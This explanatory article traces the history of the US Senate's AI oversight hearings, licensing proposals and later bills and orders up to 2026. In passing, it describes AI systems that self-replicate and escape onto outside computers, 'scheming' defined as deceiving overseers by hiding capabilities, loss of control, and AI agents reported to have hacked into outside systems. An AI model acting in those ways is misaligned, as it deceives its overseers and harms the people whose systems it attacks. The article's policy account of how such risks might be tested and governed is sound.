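# Legacy of the Senate privacy subcommittee's AI oversight hearings

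## What were the hearings, and did they set the agenda in 2023?

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings on the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). At the first and best-known hearing, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators to regulate companies like his own. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline of an AI law that would have required developers of powerful general-purpose models to hold a federal licence, which a regulator could refuse or withdraw. Congress had enacted no such requirement by December 2026.

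### Powers and programme

A Senate subcommittee can call witnesses, swear them in, question them in public and send them written questions afterwards. It publishes the answers along with any documents its members add. Members and their staff may then draft proposals from this material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the first hearing, contains testimony, written questions from four senators and ten outside submissions, one of them a report of more than 1,200 pages.

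A subcommittee cannot pass a law, or even bring one to a vote of the whole Senate. A bill normally goes through the full committee first. The majority leader then decides whether it gets time on the Senate floor, and it still needs the approval of the House of Representatives and the president's signature. Several committees also share jurisdiction over AI. At the first hearing Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that the privacy rules she wanted in place as a foundation would need decisions from both the Commerce and the Judiciary committees. At the second hearing, recorded in another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Hawley said that in his time in the Senate there had been a lot of talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards putting meaningful legislation on the floor.

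| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on AI | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (NVIDIA), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
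| 10 January 2024 | The future of journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media), David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state) |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) |

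The three hearings in 2023 dealt with regulating AI as a whole. By the third, the explicit aim was legislation, as shown by the title of the notice from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In 2024 the subject narrowed to news publishing and faked election media. The last hearing in the series was for people who had worked in or around the AI companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) provides the full text of that hearing.

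### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording in which a voice like his own warned of what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". He then said that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He said the audience might find the recording funny, but he had wondered what would have happened if it had been an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

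He then compared AI with social media, as others did throughout the morning. Congress had faced a choice over social media, he said, and had "failed to seize that moment", leaving children exposed to predators and toxic content. Others focused on Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the government had chosen to give a new industry breathing space and he was unhappy with the outcome. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the committee's senior Republican, described a mother who complains three times to a company about bullying on its app, gets no response, loses her child to suicide and cannot sue. The witnesses agreed that this should not happen again.

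Altman nonetheless resisted part of the comparison with social media. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a chatbot is a tool one person uses to produce text, so it calls for a different response than a social network does. The comparison gave senators a strong reason to act early but much less help in deciding what to require, because Section 230 concerns liability for harm and the witnesses were also discussing tests before a product's release.

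On that matter Altman was unusually forthcoming for a chief executive. He said that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, and suggested a combination of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. Durbin could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman's reply, as Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded it, had three parts:

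- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away;
- safety standards built on tests for dangerous abilities, for example whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- independent audits by experts who work for neither the company nor the agency.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman how the law would determine which models it covered. Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that regulators could move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define capabilities, though he admitted this was harder, and offhand gave two examples: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and one that could help create novel biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers. He also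 told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he had in mind licensing later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities in every area, rather than the models of the day. The licence he asked for would therefore have hardly affected the product OpenAI was then selling.

The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a Cabinet-level organisation, a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before mass release, and a power to recall products. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, argued for "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and with existing regulators in charge. Graham pressed her hard on this. She did not think a new agency was necessary, and the most she would say in favour of licences was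 "some of them, potentially, yes".

Graham said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an AI agency that could likewise issue licences and take them away. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology and "absolutely" needed an agency. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, encouraged Welch's effort to design one, and Durbin said he hoped the country would create one. Hirono saw the case for licensing but thought any scheme would need a lot of work.

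Hawley had doubts because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, which political scientists call regulatory capture. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal was not yet committed either. He warned that Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies would "run circles around" them if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

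Support for an agency crossed party lines, but on the Republican side it came only from Graham. Its four clearest advocates (Graham, Welch, Booker and Durbin) attended as members of the full committee and did not sit on the subcommittee. A same-day memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported that members had called for a federal agency, as several had. Another firm's summary, Gibson Dunn's *"Oversight of AI" and "Artificial Intelligence in Government" Hearings*, is closer to the transcript. It reported that senators and witnesses generally agreed that AI should be regulated but differed on how and how far.

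Catastrophic risk was a small part of that day's hearing. Most of the questions concerned elections, copyright, privacy, local news and work. Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Marcus objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and said the senators should find out what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", without giving specifics.

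### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Ten weeks later the witnesses put severe risks first. Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines, and that models could already supply part of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from progress so far, he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models would supply all the missing knowledge and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current AI, was more concerned with loss of control. He now thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and he roughly estimated that good regulation and liability rules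 could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Because some risk would remain, he also asked for research into countermeasures. Russell, a computer scientist, said control might fail because a system pursues a fixed objective that its designers have specified wrongly, as King Midas did with his wish. With language models, he said, the designers do not even know what the objectives are. He proposed requiring an off-switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

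These were forecasts, and the witnesses were open about their uncertainty over the dates. The forecasts still influenced the chair, Blumenthal, who had read the testimony in advance. He announced that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", which would also fund research into countermeasures. He said he saw a bipartisan consensus forming on several rules, including licensing for high-risk development. Hawley's opening statement focused on the right to sue and the power of a few corporations. Attendance fell from thirteen senators in May to five in July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, though Blumenthal noted that many members were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing.

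### Did the hearings set the agenda?

Setting an agenda can mean getting legislators to attend to a subject, or deciding which remedies they consider. The May hearing drew press attention. TechCrunch reported that week that senators focused largely on Altman during more than three hours of testimony, because of the company he ran and because he had repeatedly asked for regulation. That makes it hard to separate interest in the subcommittee's work from interest in its most famous witness.

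More hearings followed. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counted the July session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, including two held by Blumenthal's subcommittee. Two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Besides Blumenthal's, a Commerce subcommittee under John Hickenlooper heard from software trade groups, an academic and a human rights organisation on transparency (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 counted 181 AI-related federal bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before.

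Little of this can be attributed to the May hearing. The Stanford totals are annual, so they include the four and a half months before Altman testified. Some of the later hearings were already scheduled. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said at the May hearing that his intellectual property subcommittee would hold sessions on AI in June and July. Klobuchar also mentioned a bill on AI in political advertising that she had just introduced.

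The Senate had held hearings on AI before 16 May 2023, although Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called that day's hearing with Altman its first. On 30 November 2016, a Commerce subcommittee under Ted Cruz held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the witnesses. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI on 8 March 2023. The same committee's hearing on the government's use of AI began at 10 a.m. on 16 May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), at the same time as Altman's. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, went back and forth between the two rooms and remarked that it was apparently "AI Day on the hill". Altman's hearing was new in that the head of a leading AI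 company asked under oath for a licensing regime.

Several other events of those months would have pushed AI up the agenda without any help from the subcommittee:

- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a mass public.
- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.
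- On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a series of private AI Insight Forums for senators, which Lazzaro (2023), looking back that December, described as growing from a much-criticised photo opportunity into something with a wider range of informed voices.
- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

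ChatGPT and the pause letter came before the May hearing, so if anything they were among its causes, not its results. Hawley said in his opening statement that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", and he later asked the witnesses whether the letter's signatories were right. (Altman thought a pause set by the calendar was the wrong approach, and Marcus, who had signed, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally".) The commitments, the forums and the executive order came after the hearing, so it may have contributed to them, but the sequence would be the same if the White House, Schumer and the subcommittee had all been reacting to ChatGPT. Schumer had already announced his own push for AI legislation in April. Blumenthal observed in July that the White House's principles matched much of what the May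 hearing had discussed, but the White House and the subcommittee had drawn on some of the same companies, so the match does not show who influenced whom.

The case that the hearings set the agenda is stronger for remedies, although the subcommittee did not invent them. Welch reminded colleagues in May that he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had proposed a commission for digital platforms the year before, and Altman said that OpenAI had already been calling for licences. At the hearings, a prominent company and senators from both parties publicly endorsed such remedies, and this influenced what the subcommittee's leaders did next. Within weeks Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, which Blumenthal said was based on what witnesses had told them. Blumenthal had warned about weak agencies in May, but in July he asked for an agency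 to be created. In September he and Hawley, who had been sceptical of regulators, included licensing by an independent oversight body in their outline for a law.

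## Why did no licensing law follow in 2023 and 2024?

Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the licensing part of their 2023 framework into a bill, so no committee had a text to vote on. Members of the subcommittee introduced narrower AI bills, but those on liability, election deepfakes and labelling had not become law when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The reason the two senators stopped at an outline is harder to establish. They had left the most difficult questions open, and the number of organisations lobbying on AI was rising steeply while they were asking for comments.

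### From Altman's answer to the 2023 framework

The proposal began in May 2023, when Altman, answering Kennedy, suggested licences, safety tests and independent audits. Developers would be able to deploy a model only after it passed the tests. When Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid dangerous capabilities or only their use, Altman said both, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

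The framework, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, has five parts. The first would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including on employment. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included to limit regulatory capture.

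Under the other four parts, Congress would:

- let the oversight body and private individuals take action against AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognise, make clear that Section 230 does not cover AI, and directly prohibit some harms, such as explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent;
- use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations;
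- make developers disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it, and tell users when they are dealing with AI;
- make companies that use AI for consequential decisions notify the people affected and offer a human review, give consumers control over their personal data, and set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

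The framework differed from Altman's proposal in ways that mattered to OpenAI. He had told Hirono that he wanted licences for future systems, but the senators' framework covered GPT-4 by name, and OpenAI was already selling it. The senators also replaced the compulsory outside audits he had proposed with audits by the oversight body itself.

### One developer under the framework

Suppose a company has built a model about as capable as GPT-4 and wants to sell access to it.

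1. The company would have to register, because GPT-4 is the framework's own example. A firm with a somewhat weaker model could not tell whether it had to. Blumenthal and Hawley set no threshold of computing power or capability, and did not say who would set one.
2. It would give the oversight body information about the model. The duty falls on companies "developing" such models, which could mean before training starts or only before release. The text also moves between registration and licensing without explaining how they relate. Crowell & Moring's lawyers, in a summary carried by Conventus Law, took it to mean that a company must register and then pursue a licence.
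3. It would set up the four programmes. The senators required testing before deployment but named no tests and no pass mark. Altman had at least given Kennedy an example, the self-copying test.
4. The oversight body could audit the company and would then decide. It could presumably refuse a company that lacked one of the programmes, or withdraw the licence if the company let one lapse. If the company had all four in place but its model did badly in testing, the framework gives no explicit ground for refusal. It also sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal.
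5. After release the company would publish its disclosures, report serious incidents and face lawsuits over harm. If it had instead released the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy), it would have no reliable way to learn of incidents involving other people's copies. The senators did not address that case.

Altman had proposed tests that a model must pass. Read literally, the framework would instead license developers for having the right procedures, so a later bill would have had to add the standard for the model itself. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, similarly responded that before the government can license firms, it has to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm it wants them to address. CSET also noted news reports that a bill based on the framework was coming.

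### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Blumenthal presented the framework to the subcommittee as a draft. He said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated it to invite criticism. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year, correcting "we hope" to "I hope, at least", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the plan its strongest corporate endorsement. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said no single agency could deal with every harm. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve drugs and would need its own ability to assess AI. But when Hawley pressed him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13, Smith would not commit. Smith said he was not asking for trust: "that's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley pointed out that no such obligation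 existed.

Ossoff then raised questions that a licensing bill would have had to answer. He asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to build it into another product. Smith thought a company would mostly need one to deploy a model. He compared a new model to a Boeing aircraft, which the aviation regulator certifies before an airline can fly it, and suggested that developers might also notify an authority when a large training run starts and ends. Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith had no firm answer and called the problem a conundrum. A handful of models like GPT-4 would be fairly easy to regulate, he said, but an academic might build a small open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a virus.

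William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, thought the rules should depend on the application, since a model that chooses a medical procedure can do far more damage than one that controls a building's temperature. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, feared that the whole approach was too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures", which he considered necessary but easy for companies to reduce to box-checking. He wanted bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He welcomed the framework's range of tools, but his warning about box-checking applies to a licence that depends on a company having programmes in place.

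Kennedy was the most sceptical senator. He said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a carefully designed bill, and expected it to take "baby steps". He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, already had a much narrower bill, which would give consumers the right to know whether a machine had generated content and who owned the machine.

### The case against licensing

IBM objected that licensing regulates the technology and not its uses. In May, IBM's Montgomery also argued that building a new agency could delay action on present harms that existing regulators had the power to address. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a list of uses does not separate safe models from dangerous ones. Booker asked Montgomery whether she could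 imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI as well, and she said "absolutely". Regulating uses suits credit or hiring decisions, where the user is known and the harm is familiar. It offers much less protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the damage may be done by the time a regulator sees the use.

Dally raised a practical objection to licensing. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he told the subcommittee, because developers had published their algorithms, many models were open-source, and no country controlled a chokepoint. He said even a very large model's parameters would fit on a big USB drive, and that if the United States made it too hard to build models, people would build them elsewhere. Smith answered that American companies led in chips, cloud computing and the models themselves, and that export rules could link the three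 and require cloud providers to know who their customers were. Altman had said in May that the limited supply of advanced chips gave the United States leverage. Dally's employer sold those chips, and he also argued against tighter limits on exporting them. But he accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licensing.

Licensing cannot recall a model that is already on thousands of computers, but it could govern the next generation while only a few companies can afford to train it. Altman expected the number of such companies to stay small at the leading edge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that even this would not work for long, because the cost of building capable models was falling too quickly for a regulator to contain them. They also argued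 that licensing would concentrate the market, and preferred to strengthen society's defences against misuse.

Others suspected the companies' motives. Within days of Altman's testimony, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* described the licence as a "regulatory moat" that would burden his competitors with compliance costs. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reported that open-source developers saw his advocacy as a warning sign and felt that supporters of closed models had played an outsized role in the debate. Marcus had similarly told the subcommittee that rules might keep out "the little players" while only looking like action.

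Altman proposed lighter rules for smaller developers, and Smith agreed that it would be bad if only a few big firms could get a licence. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would stop officials from favouring a future employer, but would not make testing and paperwork cheaper for a start-up. Lighter rules would help, but only if the threshold is in the right place, and Smith's example of a small model that can help design a virus shows how hard it is to set. None of this proves that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors, but the economic risk is the same whatever Altman's motives were.

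In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They asked who in government would enforce such rules, how to keep their scope from growing too broad, and which standards a regulator would apply when experts had not agreed on any. They also argued that proposals to address safety, bias, privacy and other problems all at once hide conflicts between those goals, which become apparent as the proposals become more concrete. The 2023 framework was a proposal of this kind and had not yet been worked out in concrete detail.

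### The narrower bills

Hawley and Blumenthal did introduce a bill on one part of their later framework. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023 (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would remove Section 230's protection from online services when the conduct behind a claim involves generative AI. The text in AGORA (2023), an archive of AI legislation, shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where the privacy subcommittee had no say over it.

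On 13 December 2023 Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). In a letter to the Senate's leaders two days earlier, a coalition had called the bill sweeping and said it did not target any clear problem (published by the R Street Institute, a signatory, 2023). Even this short bill drew opposition from civil liberties groups as well as business. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the signatories, alongside Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress.

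On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar and Hawley, with Coons and the Maine Republican Susan Collins, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved it in May 2024, but even with bipartisan sponsors the bill did not become law.

### What stopped licensing?

The best-documented reason is that there was no licensing bill to pass. Such a bill would have faced the obstacles that stopped the other bills, and probably more. The subcommittee could not schedule a vote, and the Commerce Committee would have had a strong claim to jurisdiction over a new technology regulator. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats and their allies, with 51 seats, would have needed at least nine Republicans. Republicans also controlled the House. These obstacles may have discouraged Blumenthal and Hawley from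 drafting a licensing bill, but that is conjecture.

Schumer's private forums and the plan that followed took up time, but they left the Judiciary and Commerce committees free to write a licensing bill. The forums competed with the hearings for senators' attention and for some of the same witnesses. Smith, for example, testified in public on a Tuesday and was due to speak to senators behind closed doors the next day. Blumenthal called the two efforts complementary and thanked Schumer for his support. When Schumer's group of four senators published its plan in May 2024, it left most of the work of writing a bill to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

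Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the AI industry's lobbying campaign had worked, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. On the day of Altman's hearing, Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that companies had not yet launched major lobbying efforts on AI and that the parties had not yet divided over it. She also warned that "the will to regulate is not the same thing as ability to do so". Lobbying soon increased. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cited figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, showing that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, and 462 in 2024. A 2024 press report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, which included NVIDIA and the investment firm Andreessen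 Horowitz. Its members argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and according to the report some important lawmakers had already toned down their warnings.

Lobbyists have an interest in claiming success, and the lobbying totals count organisations on every side without showing which ones lobbied on licensing. Still, IBM and NVIDIA publicly raised their objections with the subcommittee in 2023, and by 2024 both were part of an organised effort to persuade the rest of Congress.

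## What became of the proposals after the 2024 election?

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, so Blumenthal lost the subcommittee's chair when the new Congress met in January 2025. Marsha Blackburn took over, with Klobuchar as ranking member, and Hawley became chair of the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together on AI, but they now proposed mandatory testing and left licensing for later study. Government review before release returned in 2026 through the White House, which had initially opposed it.

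### The turn of 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked the subcommittee for an agency to license only models above a threshold. That request does not flatly contradict his 2025 answer, because Cruz had asked about a "heavy-handed" system. But Altman did not repeat the request, and he now argued for light federal rules in place of a patchwork of state ones.

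Congress next considered a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed it as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium from the bill. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

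Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed in December, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law that would preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so preemption still depended on Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in favour of it. Some Democrats were open to a limited version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

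### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. It applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" AI system for commerce, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. GPT-4, the example given in the 2023 framework, probably took fewer.

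The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Altman had wanted regulators to be able to change the threshold themselves. Under this bill, a company that built an equally capable system with less computing power would escape the rules until Congress acted.

The bill would require covered developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would cover a company as soon as the company took steps to begin a training run. On request, developers would have to hand over anything needed for the programme, which may include their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system.

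The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the senators defined as any of the following, or an attempt at one:

- loss of control;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- scheming, which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding what the system can do;
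- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

Some of these risks are much easier to test for than others. Red teams (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, but no laboratory test will show what the model would do to the labour market. The definition of loss of control is also wide enough to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which describes many ordinary software faults. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by outside experts.

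A developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, even if it had released nothing. It would also be barred from deploying the system, whether by selling it, giving outsiders access or publishing it as open source. Using the system inside the company does not count as deployment.

The ban depends only on whether a developer takes part. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer whose model did badly in testing could still release it after giving the department what it asked for. It is less clear whether a developer could release a model during testing, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. Either way, the department could not refuse permission on the grounds that a model was dangerous, so the bill does not create a licensing system.

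The bill leaves open the possibility of licensing later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification, licensing and perhaps a new agency. The Secretary would then update the plan every year. The department would also draw up options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

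The Senate referred the Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed that referral as the latest action. The idea did spread to a much larger draft AI bill from the office of Senator Blackburn, another Republican. One title of the draft has the same section headings as the Risk Evaluation Act, on the obligation to participate and the evaluation programme. Another is named after the GUARD Act, a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI companions.

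### The request for a vote and the hearing of September 2026

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. AI companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked into outside systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly of existential risks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the senators wrote that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough."

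The proposals did not get a vote before the election recess. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for six weeks, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

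Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired, which usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He had invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI responded that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

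The day before the hearing, Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. By 1 October he had introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The right to sue had been Hawley's preferred remedy since the first hearing in 2023.

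Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability. Under that standard, a victim only has to show that the product caused the harm, whereas proving recklessness generally requires showing that the company disregarded a serious risk it knew about. Ohm also warned that hacking laws might not cover AI agents in some cases, because prosecutors have to prove intent, a standard Congress wrote for people.

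Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the Risk Evaluation Act again. The two bills could reinforce each other, since a government report of a dangerous test result would be good evidence that the developer knew of the risk. However, much of the testing would be classified, which could make the results hard to use in court. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted evaluators embedded in companies during development. He also wanted developers to keep records of their agents' written reasoning.

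Most of the Republicans on the panel were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, but Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and information sharing. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, saw a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

### Review before release returns through the executive

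By then the administration had been intervening in model releases for more than three months. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The White House drafted an order that would reportedly have asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump reportedly worried that this would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, and the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

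The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access to it. The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. The order sets no timetable for public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

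Trump's order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, attributed this disclaimer to a fear that voluntary review would become licensing. Altman, who had called prior approval disastrous a year earlier, posted that the order "gets the balance right".

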